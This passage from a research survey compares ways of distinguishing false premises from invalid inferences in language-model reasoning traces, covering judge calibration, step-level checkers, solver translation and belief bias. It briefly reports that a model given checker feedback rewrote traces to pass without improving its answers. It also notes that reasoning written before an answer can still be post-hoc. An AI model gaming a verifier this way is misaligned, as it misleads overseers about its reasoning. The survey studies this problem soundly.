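- **Sensitivity:** the share of traces with a false premise in which the judge finds one.
- **Specificity:** the share of traces without a false premise in which the judge finds none.

If both are known, a simple formula recovers the true share of traces with a false premise from the share that the judge reports:

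true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the values Lee and colleagues use for illustration, and that 20% of traces contain a false premise. The judge flags 90% of those and 30% of the rest, which comes to 18% + 24%, or 42% of all traces, more than twice the true share. The formula corrects this to (0.42 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), which is 0.20. If more than 75% of traces contained a false premise, the same judge would report too few. Nobody can apply the correction to GPT-5-mini's verdicts yet, because the paper gives neither its sensitivity nor its specificity.

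The method also extends to more than two categories, so it could cover the four cells if the researcher knew how often traces that truly belong in each cell receive each label. However, it corrects the estimated share of traces in each cell, not the labels of individual traces. A researcher who learned that 20% of traces contained a false premise would still not know which of the flagged traces did.

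Lee and colleagues say that about 200 human labels are enough for a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide, but their example is favourable. The judge's uncorrected share in that example is 30%, which is exactly what its false alarms alone would produce, so the corrected share is zero and the interval can't extend below zero. If the uncorrected share were 50%, their formula would give an interval about 21 points wide from 200 labels, even with an unlimited number of judged traces. An interval that wide might be enough to show that false premises are common, but not to detect a modest difference between two models.

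A judge may also make more mistakes on one model's traces than on another's, which makes it harder to compare models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that researchers need to justify using a single set of human labels to correct the results for several models. GPT-5-mini graded traces from five models on four tasks at many steering strengths, and these ranged from the tidy limes trace to the text about "choyevness". A test set would need enough traces of each kind across that range to show whether the judge's error rates differ.

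Every trace that GPT-5-mini graded had a wrong answer, so the study can't show whether the judge recognises good reasoning. Including correct traces would make false alarms visible, just as the five sound labels are now. Grading every trace a second time without the correct answer in the prompt would show how much the verdicts depend on it.

Researchers could build some test traces whose labels they know in advance. Cox and colleagues already have most of the material, from an experiment on whether models follow their own reasoning. They had GPT-5 slightly edit the reasoning behind a correct answer, for instance by adding a negation or swapping a word, so that it implied the opposite answer. Edited reasoning followed by that wrong answer is a confabulation. The original reasoning followed by the same wrong answer is a non-entailment, if the original premises were true. A person would have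 to check the edits. These traces would be cleaner than most steered ones, so a good score wouldn't prove much about harder cases, but a judge that can't sort these pairs is unlikely to do better on traces with unplanted faults.

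## How can the two failures be checked step by step?

Researchers check each step separately to find which premise is false or where the reasoning goes wrong. A judge that gives one verdict on all the premises and another on the inference doesn't show this. The clearest early example of step-by-step checking is REVEAL (Reasoning Verification Evaluation), a set of labelled traces that Jacovi and colleagues published in 2024. The language models involved are now old, but later methods still have to solve the same problems.

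### Separate checks for facts and inferences

In REVEAL, annotators first classify each step as factual, logical or both. A factual step brings in knowledge that needs checking against a source, while a logical step only draws an inference from the question or earlier steps. About 59% of the steps were factual, 40% were logical, and 1% were both.

Software first replaces the pronouns in each factual step with names, because nobody can check "he plays basketball" without knowing who "he" is. It then retrieves three paragraphs from Wikipedia for the step. Annotators mark whether each paragraph fully supports, partially supports, contradicts or doesn't support the step, and stop when one fully supports or contradicts it. Researchers call this kind of check attribution.

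For each logical step, annotators decide whether it follows from the question and the earlier steps, assuming that every outside fact in the trace is true. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked whether California or Texas has the larger population. Its first step says that Texas has 39.53 million people, its second says that California has 39.24 million, and its third concludes that Texas has more, so it answers "Texas". The figure for Texas is wrong, so the first step should fail the factual check. The third step passes the logical check, because 39.53 is more than 39.24. The trace is therefore a confabulation, and the labels show which premise is responsible. If the model had concluded from the same figures that California has more people, the third step would have failed the logical check, even though the answer would have been right.

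The annotators did the two checks as separate tasks, often with different people on each, because concentrating on one can interfere with the other. The whole-trace judge described above returns both verdicts in one reply, so its verdict on the premises can influence its verdict on the inference.

The main part of REVEAL contains 1,002 answers to 704 questions, with 3,360 steps in all. To measure agreement among the annotators, usually five per step, Jacovi and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of annotators:

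α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. It was 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for logical ones, so the annotators disagreed about half as much as they would have by chance. They had been trained, had completed three pilot rounds, and spent five to ten minutes on each step. The 1,002 answers leave out the disputed 18% of traces, so any program evaluated on the main set is tested on the easier cases.

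### What "unsupported" means

In 77.3% of the answers, at least one step lacked full support from the retrieved paragraphs, while only 18.5% contained a logical error. Of the 1,002 answers, 200 had neither fault, so about 16% of all answers had both and about 3% had only a logical error.

The 77.3% includes true premises as well as false ones. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 of the steps that annotators had marked as unsupported and found that 19 were false. With a sample this small, the share of false steps among all those marked unsupported could be anywhere from a third to nearly two thirds. The other 21 steps were true, but annotators had judged that the paragraphs didn't support them. One was "Being out at second is part of baseball", which few encyclopaedia articles state. Another said that a computer scientist belonged to the Association for Computing Machinery. The paragraph did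 support this, but it used the abbreviation "ACM".

This uncertainty also affects the count of non-entailments. The share of answers with true premises and a bad inference would be about 3% if every unsupported step were false, and 18.5% if every unsupported step were true. A step-level scheme that checks support instead of truth can therefore both overstate confabulation and understate non-entailment.

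### Automatic checkers

A natural language inference (NLI) model can in principle do both checks. It takes two texts and gives a score between 0 and 1 for whether the first entails the second. To check a fact, a researcher gives it the Wikipedia paragraph and then the step. To check an inference, the researcher replaces the paragraph with the earlier steps of the trace.

Jacovi and colleagues tested an NLI model with 11 billion parameters, along with four general language models that they prompted with worked examples. They scored each checker by macro-F1. For a single label, F1 combines precision (how many of the steps given that label deserve it) with recall (how many of the steps that deserve it get it):

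F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average over all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The scores, out of 100, were:

| Checker | Facts: supported or not | Facts: supported, contradicted or neither | Inferences | Whole trace, single verdict | Whole trace, combined step verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | 88.4 | 55.0 | 47.3 | – | – |
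| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 | 61.9 | 76.4 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 85.1 | 66.0 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 58.1 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 51.3 | 59.4 | 35.6 | 71.9 |
| Flan-UL2-20B | 65.2 | 50.4 | 59.4 | 41.5 | 54.4 |

Although the NLI model was much smaller than most of the others, it was the best at deciding whether a paragraph supports a fact. However, it was the worst at judging inferences, scoring only 47.3. A program that accepted every inference would have scored 44.4, because about 80% of the inferences in the test were correct. The NLI model's F1 was 57.6 for correct inferences and 37.1 for incorrect ones, which implies that it rejected more than half of the correct inferences. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that training on simple factual claims does not prepare a model for complex arguments.

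Even on facts, the NLI model's high score fell to 55.0 when it also had to distinguish steps that the paragraph contradicted from steps that it neither supported nor contradicted. A confabulation requires a false premise, and a checker that only reports missing support can't establish that a premise is false.

All four language models judged whole traces better when a program combined their verdicts on the steps than when they gave a single verdict on the whole trace. Because 80% of the traces were incorrect, calling every trace incorrect would have scored 44.4. Three of the four models scored below that when they gave a single verdict.

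The same imbalance probably makes the combined method look better than it would elsewhere. A trace passes only if every step passes, so each extra step is another chance to reject it, and most traces in this test should have been rejected. REVEAL's traces averaged 3.4 steps, but current reasoning models often write traces of 50 steps or more. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of good steps, and its errors are independent, a faultless 50-step trace has only an 8% chance of passing.

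### Linking each step to its premises

Jacovi and colleagues did not label the logic of any step after a bad inference, so their labels don't show whether the later reasoning is valid. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by recording which earlier steps each step depends on. It defines a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify that step.

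Suppose a question says that a shirt costs $20 and a pair of trousers costs $30. A model writes that one outfit costs $60, that two outfits therefore cost $120, and that the shirt is cheaper than the trousers. The first step is a miscalculation. The second is correct arithmetic based on a false premise, which Mukherjee and colleagues call an accumulation error. The third is correct despite the earlier mistake because it depends only on the prices in the question.

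An accumulation error is a confabulation on the scale of one step. The method finds such errors in three stages:

1. A language model lists the premises of each step.
2. A language model checks each step for mathematical mistakes on their own and for logical consistency with the listed premises. It doesn't see the rest of the trace.
3. A program follows the links. If a step passed its own checks but one of its premises is wrong, the program labels it an accumulation error.

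In the ordinary approach, the language model sees the question and the whole trace so far, and chooses among all the labels at once. The next table compares the percentage of steps that each checker labelled correctly under the two approaches, on grade-school mathematics problems that a small model had answered wrongly.

| Type of step | Llama 3.1 70B, whole trace | Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | GPT-4o, whole trace | GPT-4o, premises only |
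|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8 | 88.8 | 95.8 | 94.2 |
| Contains its own error | 60.9 | 75.3 | 48.2 | 55.1 |
| Accumulation error | 12.0 | 57.5 | 13.2 | 44.9 |

Both models missed nearly nine in ten accumulation errors without the links, but only about half with them. Most of the improvement probably comes from the language model only having to find the original error, while the program traces which later steps inherit it.

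Checking each step against only its premises causes more false alarms, especially with small models. On problems that had been solved correctly, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 91.9% of steps correctly when given the whole trace, but only 65.4% when given the premises it had picked out itself. Missing a premise does more harm than including an unnecessary one, because a valid step can look like a non sequitur without it. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore care most about recall, the share of true premises that a model finds. Recall on the grade-school problems was 97.6% for Llama 3.1 70B and 94.4% for GPT-4o.

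These figures depend on reference labels written by another language model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Two of the researchers inspected 71 examples and found problems with the error labels in 5. Checkers also did better on planted errors than on natural ones. GPT-4o with premise links scored 86.7% on solutions with planted errors and 65.2% on solutions that were wrong to begin with. Test traces with planted faults, like those suggested above for the whole-trace judge, may therefore make a checker look more capable than it is.

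The method separates original errors from inherited ones better than it separates false statements from bad inferences. Mukherjee and colleagues started with separate labels for mathematical errors and logical inconsistencies, but merged them for scoring because models so often mistook one for the other.

### Translating steps into logic

A logic solver can prove that one formula follows from others, which neither an NLI model nor a prompted language model can do, but the trace must first be translated into formulas. In the program by Feng and colleagues described earlier, a language model translates the steps and proposes missing premises, and the solver Z3 does the proofs. The program reports a contradiction if a step conflicts with what the trace has already established. It labels a step ungrounded if the step doesn't follow even with the proposed premises.

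In the trace about Charlie, who was born in 2005, the model must determine whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023. It generates the rule that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. The source document's rule is broader and covers anyone under 21 who lives with a parent. The program adds this rule as a premise, and the solver proves that the model's narrower rule follows from it. The trace has already established that Charlie is at most 18 and lives with his father, so the conclusion that he qualifies passes without further premises.

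Feng and colleagues say that the program would have found a contradiction if the model had written that Charlie was "at most 15", but the premises in their example don't produce one. The age rule quoted earlier makes Charlie at most 18, which leaves open that Charlie is at most 15. The step is therefore "ungrounded", because the premises neither prove it nor contradict it. A contradiction would need a second premise that sets a minimum age. Even when a solver does the proofs, the reported error type can depend on which premises the language model supplied.

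The label "ungrounded" also covers both failures, so it doesn't distinguish between them. A factual claim is ungrounded if it has no support in the question, the documents or common sense, and so is a conclusion that no acceptable premise can connect to the earlier steps. An added premise can make even a bad step valid, as in the limes trace, so Feng and colleagues use another language model to judge the added premises. That model accepted 84% to 93% of the premises drawn from common sense, depending on the dataset.

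Traces that passed had the right answer more often than traces overall. On the logic puzzles, 94.1% of the traces that passed had the right answer, compared with 75.8% of all traces. The figures were 87.0% and 80.0% for tax law, and 84.3% and 81.4% for biomedical questions. Only about 86 biomedical traces passed, so that difference of about three percentage points could easily be chance.

Passing became less informative once the model could revise its failed traces, because the program's error reports helped it write traces that passed but didn't improve its answers. When Feng and colleagues showed the model these reports and let it rewrite the traces, the pass rate on the puzzles rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, while the share of correct answers fell slightly, from 75.8% to 74.1%.

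### A trace as a program

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates a trace into something closer to a computer program. A language model first reads only the question and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints. A second call then rewrites the trace as a series of steps, each with one of four types that determines how the step is checked.

One of the starting states in their paper is a robot at (3, 4) that faces east. Suppose that it has to move forward once and then turn left, and that a model works out where it ends up:

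| Type | Step in the example | Who or what checks it | An error that the check should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSUME | Moving east adds 1 to the first coordinate | A language model compares it with the context of the problem | Moving east adds 1 to the second coordinate |
| COMPUTE | The new position is (3 + 1, 4), or (4, 4) | A program repeats the calculation | The new position is (5, 4) |
| DEDUCE | The robot faces east and turns left, so it faces north | A language model judges whether the claim follows from the stated premises | The robot turns left, so it faces south |
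| CONCLUDE | The robot is at (4, 4) and faces north | A language model compares it with the earlier claims | The robot is at (4, 4) and faces east |

A program also checks that each step relies only on facts and earlier steps, which rules out circular arguments. It checks constraints separately after every step. If the question had forbidden the robot to enter (4, 4), the trace would fail even though each of its steps is correct.

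This comes closer to separating the two failures than the solver's labels do. A failed ASSUME step is a false premise, and a failed DEDUCE step is an unsupported inference. A failed COMPUTE step is a miscalculation, which later steps may use as a false premise. The ASSUME check compares a premise only with the problem, so it suits self-contained puzzles better than questions that depend on outside facts. For a question about LeBron James, for example, the language model that reads the question would have to supply the fact that he plays basketball.

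The system correctly classified 89.5% of the grade-school solutions in ProcessBench as faulty or not. It accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the good ones. Zhong and colleagues call this a small-scale test, and it doesn't measure how often the system identified the right kind of fault.

Most of the results are about whether a model gives better answers when it receives the error reports and has up to five rounds of checking. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model, improved from 25 to 27 correct answers on the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Its success rate at planning routes for a robot rose from 60.3% to 89.3%. Its success rate on questions about family relationships rose from 36.0% to 70.0%, but a simpler method, in which the model writes and answers its own checking questions, reached 70.3%.

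That last result is probably because kinship, unlike arithmetic, is not easy to run as a program. Zhong and colleagues report that a program could check 80.7% of the COMPUTE steps in the competition problems but only 2.8% in the family questions, where a language model had to judge nearly everything. When they replaced the mechanical checks with language-model verdicts throughout, the score fell from 90.0% to 83.3% on AIME 2025, a difference of two problems, and from 82% to 77% on the largest robot worlds.

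Better final answers are only indirect evidence that the checks are accurate. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should evaluate whether the reasoning trace itself is valid and faithful, because final answers give little information about how a model went wrong.

### How translation fails

A solver or calculator checks a translation of the trace, so its result applies to the original text only if the translation is accurate. Some translation failures are obvious, because when Feng and colleagues' program can't express a step, as in the tax-law trace, it marks the step as untranslatable. The reader then at least knows that the step wasn't checked.

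A translation that runs but changes the meaning is more dangerous. If the model writes that the robot "turns left and faces south", and the translator corrects this to "faces north", the check will pass a step that the model never wrote. A translator can also make a correct step fail by mistranslating a condition. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their program can prove the translated reasoning follows from the premises it inferred, but can't guarantee that the original reasoning or those premises are correct.

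Zhong and colleagues worry most that a translator that has read the trace will omit context that would reveal the trace's errors. For example, if the robot in the trace enters a forbidden cell, the translator might leave out the rule against it. Their system therefore extracts the context before any model is given the reasoning. This separation gained one extra problem out of 30 on AIME 2025. It also improved results on robot planning, but results on the family questions were slightly worse.

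Their instructions for the second stage partly undo this protection by telling the translator to add to the context any assumption that is stated in the trace but was missed in the first stage. A false assumption could get into the context this way, and a checker that compares the ASSUME step with the enlarged context would find that the two agree. The paper doesn't test how often this happens.

To test whether poor translations caused the system's mistakes, Zhong and colleagues had a language model rate the accuracy of translations from 400 robot-planning trials from 1 to 10. The average was 7.72 when the system's verdict on the trace was right and 7.55 when it was wrong. They take this as evidence that better translation leads to better checking, but the gap is small, and both averages fall in the band that the rating instructions describe as mostly faithful with minor omissions. Either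 most of the wrong verdicts had another cause, or the rater missed the same errors as the translator.

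## Do classifiers mistake falsehood for bad logic?

To recognise a confabulated trace that ends in a wrong answer, a classifier has to judge that the answer is false but follows from the premises. People find this hard. They tend to accept invalid arguments for plausible conclusions and reject valid arguments for implausible ones. Psychologists call this belief bias, and language model researchers often call it a content effect.

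To measure belief bias, researchers vary the form of an argument and the believability of its conclusion separately. This gives four combinations:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All canines are mammals. No mammals are fish. So no canines are fish. | All canines are fish. No fish are mammals. So no canines are mammals. |
| Invalid | Not all canines are fish. No fish are mammals. So all canines are mammals. | Not all birds are fish. No fish are mammals. So all birds are mammals. |

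The two arguments in each row have the same form, so a classifier that considers only form labels them the same way. A classifier with belief bias tends to label the left column valid and the right column invalid. Those labels are correct for the top left and bottom right cells, though the classifier reached them without doing any logic, and wrong for the other two.

If a judge knows that a trace's answer is wrong, the trace belongs in the right-hand column, and belief bias pushes the judge toward "does not follow". That verdict is correct for a non-entailment, though the judge may have reached it for a bad reason, but it is incorrect for a confabulation. A judge that has also found the confabulation's false premise will label the trace a mixed failure. When the answer is right, belief bias pushes the judge toward accepting the inference. The trace that went from James's height to the plausibility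 of his free throw has a believable conclusion, so a biased judge may accept the inference and call the trace sound.

### Familiar conclusions

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence of this bias in language models in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. They gave models pairs of statements and asked whether the first entails the second. In a separate prompt, they asked whether the second statement was true, false or unknown, to see whether the model seemed to remember it from its training text.

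McKenna and colleagues then replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. An "entails" verdict on an altered pair was therefore almost always a mistake, though a manual check found that 9.6% of the random premises did entail the conclusion by accident. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were respectively 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to make this mistake when they considered the conclusion true. The researchers call this attestation bias. LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained on text, so the bias must come from pretraining.

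McKenna and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to the problem of judging a confabulated trace. They kept the inference and swapped the names, so that "India exports tons of rice, so India exports rice" became "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith, so Helsinki exports Granny Smith". The new conclusion follows just as well, but nothing but the premise supports it. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the valid inferences with the original names, 55.3% with random well-known names and 66.5% with random obscure ones. McKenna and colleagues suggest that the more a model's training data covers something, the worse it does at new inferences about it.

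On a scale where guessing earns 0 and perfect judgement earns 100, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where the familiarity of the conclusion pointed to the right verdict and 10.8 on pairs where it pointed to the wrong one.

These models are long obsolete, but some newer ones have the same bias. *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports it in models including DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small model trained to reason at length before answering.

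### Tests with syllogisms

Syllogisms, such as the arguments about canines, suit this kind of test because their validity is never in dispute. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) gave 160 of them to 14 models. Validity and believability agreed in 82 and conflicted in the other 78. The best models were less than 2 percentage points more accurate when the two agreed, a difference of one or two syllogisms. For weaker models, the gap reached 46.9 points.

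The test may understate the bias. The 122 conclusions it labels "unbelievable" include abstract ones, which a reader has no reason to disbelieve. A valid argument with an abstract conclusion is therefore listed as a conflict between validity and believability when there is none.

SemEval, a workshop where research groups build systems for a shared task, ran a competition in 2026 with a more careful design. The systems had to judge whether syllogisms were valid, regardless of plausibility. The invalid argument about canines in the table is a simplified version of the organisers' own example. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes one of the entries, the dataset has 960 syllogisms, balanced across the four combinations of validity and plausibility.

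The organisers measure the content effect with two kinds of comparison. One is between valid and invalid arguments that are equally plausible, and the other is between plausible and implausible arguments that are equally valid. The total content effect is the average of these differences in accuracy. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the formula that combines it with overall accuracy:

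combined score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

Suppose a judge is right about 95% of the arguments where validity and believability agree, and 75% of those where they conflict. Its overall accuracy is 85%. Every comparison gives a difference of 20 percentage points, so its content effect is 20 and its combined score is 85 / (1 + ln 21), or about 21. A judge with 85% accuracy in all four combinations of validity and believability would score 85. The penalty is harsh, but it usefully distinguishes the two judges, because only the second judge's mistakes are unrelated to belief.

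Other recent tests also find the effect, mostly in models well behind the best. *Do Diagrams Help Large Language Models Reason?* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini, which were already old when the paper appeared, did substantially worse on syllogisms with implausible content. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) looks for the cause in how models internally represent validity and plausibility.

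A current frontier model might therefore show almost no belief bias on a three-line syllogism. This is weaker evidence that it would judge reasoning traces without bias, because traces are longer, leave premises out and rely on an everyday sense of "follows". The answer can influence a judge more when the judge has to decide whether a gap in the argument is acceptable. Researchers also often choose smaller, cheaper models as judges, and weaker models showed the largest biases in the syllogism tests.

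### Does skill at checking facts carry over to inferences?

A classifier could also confuse the two failures because it is good at only one of the checks. Lee and Hockenmaier compared published scores for the same evaluators on different criteria. On REVEAL, the set of labelled traces described earlier, they found only a weak correlation between how well an evaluator checked facts and how well it checked inferences. They conclude that using one model for both checks can give poor results.

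The correlation between the two checks is about 0.08 across the five evaluators, based on the REVEAL scores given earlier. It rises to about 0.68 among the four general language models when the NLI model, which was the best at checking facts and the worst at checking inferences, is left out. Four points are too few to establish much, but they suggest that the warning applies mainly to classifiers trained for a narrow task. A general language model that is good at one check may well be good at the other.

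Lee and Hockenmaier found a closer relationship in a different set of evaluations, which covered mathematical reasoning. Evaluators that were good at noticing contradictions between two steps were also good at noticing when a step lacked a necessary premise. Both skills involve comparing parts of the trace with each other, whereas checking a fact means comparing the trace with something outside it.

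These correlations do not measure belief bias. An evaluator may misjudge inferences because it is bad at logic in general, in which case it would err just as often when every premise is true.

### How biased verdicts change the counts

Suppose that a researcher has 100 traces with wrong answers, of which 50 are confabulations and 50 are non-entailments. The judge finds every real fault, but sometimes adds one that isn't there. In 20% of the confabulations, it lets the false answer influence its verdict on the inference and says that the answer does not follow. In 10% of the non-entailments, it wrongly reports a false premise, perhaps because it has counted the wrong answer as one. The results are:

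| True failure | Labelled confabulation | Labelled non-entailment | Labelled mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 40 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Non-entailment | 0 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 45 | 15 | 100 |

The judge labels 15 failures as mixed, although none are. Its labels also make non-entailment look more common than confabulation, when the two are equally common. If the true split had been 52 confabulations to 48 non-entailments, the expected counts would be about 42 and 43, reversing the order.

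The individual verdicts look better than the labels. The judge finds a false premise in 55 traces and a bad inference in 60, though each occurs in only 50. But each of its 15 mistakes moves a trace from a pure cell to the mixed cell, and GPT-5-mini's labels also tended to move there in the retest.

If the researcher knew both error rates and knew that no trace had both faults, they could correct the counts by division, since 40 / 0.8 and 45 / 0.9 are both 50. But real collections probably contain some traces with both faults, and a judge can miss one of the two. Suppose the researcher adds 40 such traces and the judge overlooks the bad inference in a quarter of them. The judge labels those 10 traces confabulation, which raises that count from 40 to the correct 50, even though a fifth of the traces in it have both faults and were included by mistake.

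### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore what it knows. McKenna and colleagues tried this and found little change. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also had models reason step by step, with an instruction to ignore the "meaning, realism, or plausibility of the statements", but the content effect remained. One model called an invalid syllogism about birds and cows "a classic example of a valid deductive argument", apparently because birds are obviously not cows. A judge's explanation can therefore contain the same bias as its verdict.

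In Cheng and colleagues' tests, step-by-step prompts reduced bias, but training reduced it more. DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B initially scored 26.04 on their measure of bias. Prompting it to reason step by step lowered the score to 15.10. Fine-tuning it on counterfactual examples, where remembered facts don't help determine the right verdict, lowered it to 7.58.

Researchers can also hide the content by replacing names with labels such as "location X" and "food Y". When McKenna and colleagues did this, familiarity mattered less. The gap between pairs where familiarity helped and pairs where it misled shrank from 74.2 points to 48.3 for GPT-3.5, and from 47.6 to 11.5 for PaLM. However, PaLM recognised only 50.8% of the valid inferences, down from 76.2%. The models also relied more on another shortcut, answering "entails" when the premise used rarer words than the conclusion.

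Replacing names can remove information that the reasoning depends on. Suppose a model writes that James plays for the Lakers and that free throws are part of basketball, so it is plausible that he shot a free throw. If the first claim becomes "person X plays for team Y", the judge can no longer tell that the team plays basketball, and a reasonable inference looks like a non sequitur.

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the bias. In its method, a model rewrites the premise as several similar statements that are familiar and true, judges the inference for each, and combines the verdicts. In the trace that says James plays soccer and cannot plausibly have shot a free throw, replacing James with Lionel Messi would make the premises and conclusion believable, so a judge would have no reason to reject the inference for its content.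 The same substitution could also make a bad argument look good, so a judge would need to see some versions with false conclusions too.

Formal methods avoid the problem because the language model no longer judges validity. The system that Fu, He and colleagues (2026) entered in the SemEval competition extracts the form of each syllogism and looks it up in a table of the 24 valid forms. Its combined score on the basic English task was 100.0, which requires perfect accuracy and no content effect. In the UFAL-CUNI entry, a small language model translates the argument and a theorem prover judges whether it is valid. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that training small models on symbolic notation without a prover reduced content bias but gave a combined score of only 27.80.

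Few reasoning traces are syllogisms, and no table lists every way one everyday statement can support another. The translation problems described above still apply to ordinary traces, and belief bias could make those problems worse if a translator corrects premises that seem absurd.

Two other precautions are to ask about the premises and the inference in separate calls, and to withhold the correct answer from the judge. Both remove an obvious source of influence, but McKenna and colleagues' results suggest that neither is enough. Their models judged entailment in a separate prompt, without being told whether the conclusion was true, and still favoured conclusions they had memorised. Similarly, a judge's stored knowledge that James plays basketball can make it treat the conclusion about his free throw as unbelievable, even without the correct answer.

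Researchers can measure how much this affects a judge by giving it pairs of traces with the same argument but different content, such as the soccer trace about James and its counterpart about Messi. The inference is equally good in both, so if the judge accepts it more often for Messi, it is responding to the content. Researchers also need pairs of bad arguments, because a judge that accepts every inference would treat James and Messi alike.

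## Which failure is more common in ordinary model output?

Which failure is more common depends on the task. False premises outnumber bad inferences when a model has to recall facts or find them in documents. In REVEAL, for example, far more answers had an unsupported fact than a logical error. Bad inferences are more common when the question supplies every fact the model needs. The balance also depends on whether the model explains itself before or after it answers, and on what researchers count as a premise.

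"Ordinary" here means only that nobody altered the model's internal activations. The studies below all used test questions rather than everyday conversations, and several looked at one narrow kind of failure, so their percentages don't measure how often either failure occurs in general use.

Some of these studies report two overlapping rates: how often a trace has a false premise, and how often its answer doesn't follow. These rates show which pure failure is more common, because traces with both faults count equally towards each. If 30% of traces have a false premise and 20% have an answer that doesn't follow, pure confabulation is 10 percentage points more common than pure non-entailment, however large the overlap. The rates don't give the ratio, which would be 30 to 20 with no overlap but 15 to 5 if 15% of traces had both faults.

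### Explaining before or after the answer

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, were among the first to measure this. They tested four language models, mainly InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. They called an explanation factual if it agreed with the passage given to the model, and consistent if a human reader would say that the answer follows from it.

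Their simplest task used artificial passages that state who hangs out with whom and what each person does, followed by a question such as "Who hangs out with a student?" A correct explanation consists of two sentences from the passage, so a program could check it. Each model answered 250 questions twice, once with the explanation first and once with the answer first. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed each check.

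| Model | Explanation first: factual | Explanation first: consistent | Answer first: factual | Answer first: consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 77.2 | 47.2 | 64.0 | 81.2 |
| GPT-3 | 59.2 | 64.8 | 52.4 | 83.2 |
| InstructGPT | 72.8 | 64.8 | 51.6 | 95.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | 91.6 | 85.2 | 83.2 | 96.4 |

When InstructGPT explained first, 27.2% of its explanations misstated the passage and 35.2% did not support its answer. When it answered first, 48.4% misstated the passage and 4.8% did not support its answer. The more common failure also changed with the order for OPT and text-davinci-002. In both orders, GPT-3's explanations misstated the passage more often than they failed to support its answer, but they too became less factual and more consistent with its answers when it answered first.

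This is probably because a model that has already answered can only fit its explanation to the answer. Suppose a passage says that Danielle is a student, Thomas is a plumber, Mary hangs out with Danielle, and James hangs out with Thomas, and the model is asked who hangs out with a student. If it answers "James", the obvious explanation is that Thomas is a student and James hangs out with him, which supports the answer but contradicts the passage. A model that explains first may correctly write that Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with her, and then still answer "James".

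The same reversal did not appear on a harder task, in which InstructGPT answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs mixed with misleading ones. Ye and Durrett labelled these explanations by hand. When the explanation came before the answer, 20.4% of explanations misstated the paragraphs and 8.8% did not support the answer. These figures rose to 30.8% and 18.0% when the answer came first. False premises were more common than unsupported conclusions in both orders.

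Two InstructGPT replies from this task show the difference between the failures. One stated that a manga series had 64 chapters and answered "64", but the passage gave 24 for that series and 64 for a decoy. The other gave the correct birth years from the passage, 1835 for George Atzerodt and 1808 for Andrew Johnson, but named Atzerodt as the older man.

Ye and Durrett also used flawed explanations to predict wrong answers. On the artificial task, with the answer given before the explanation, they could correctly predict whether the answer was right 89.6% of the time by checking if the explanation was factual. Checking if it was consistent worked only 57.2% of the time, since nearly every explanation was consistent. They then took the first of InstructGPT's five most likely answers, in order, whose explanation matched the passage, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

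On the other tasks, where no program could check the facts exactly, they measured how many words the explanation shared with the source text. This measure is crude, but on a test of natural language inference, a correction that used it along with the model's own probabilities reached 68.5% accuracy, compared with 65.4% for the probabilities alone.

InstructGPT is long obsolete, and current reasoning models write their traces before their answers, as in the explanation-first condition. However, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that reasoning can come before an answer without causing it. A model whose reasoning is post-hoc may fit its trace to the answer, as InstructGPT did when it answered first.

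### Facts that are supplied, scattered or missing

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the task matters, because it tested the same ten models on different tasks. Eight were open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, and the other two were Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. Half of the datasets came from logical reasoning exams, where a short passage supplies the premises. The other half asked questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages.

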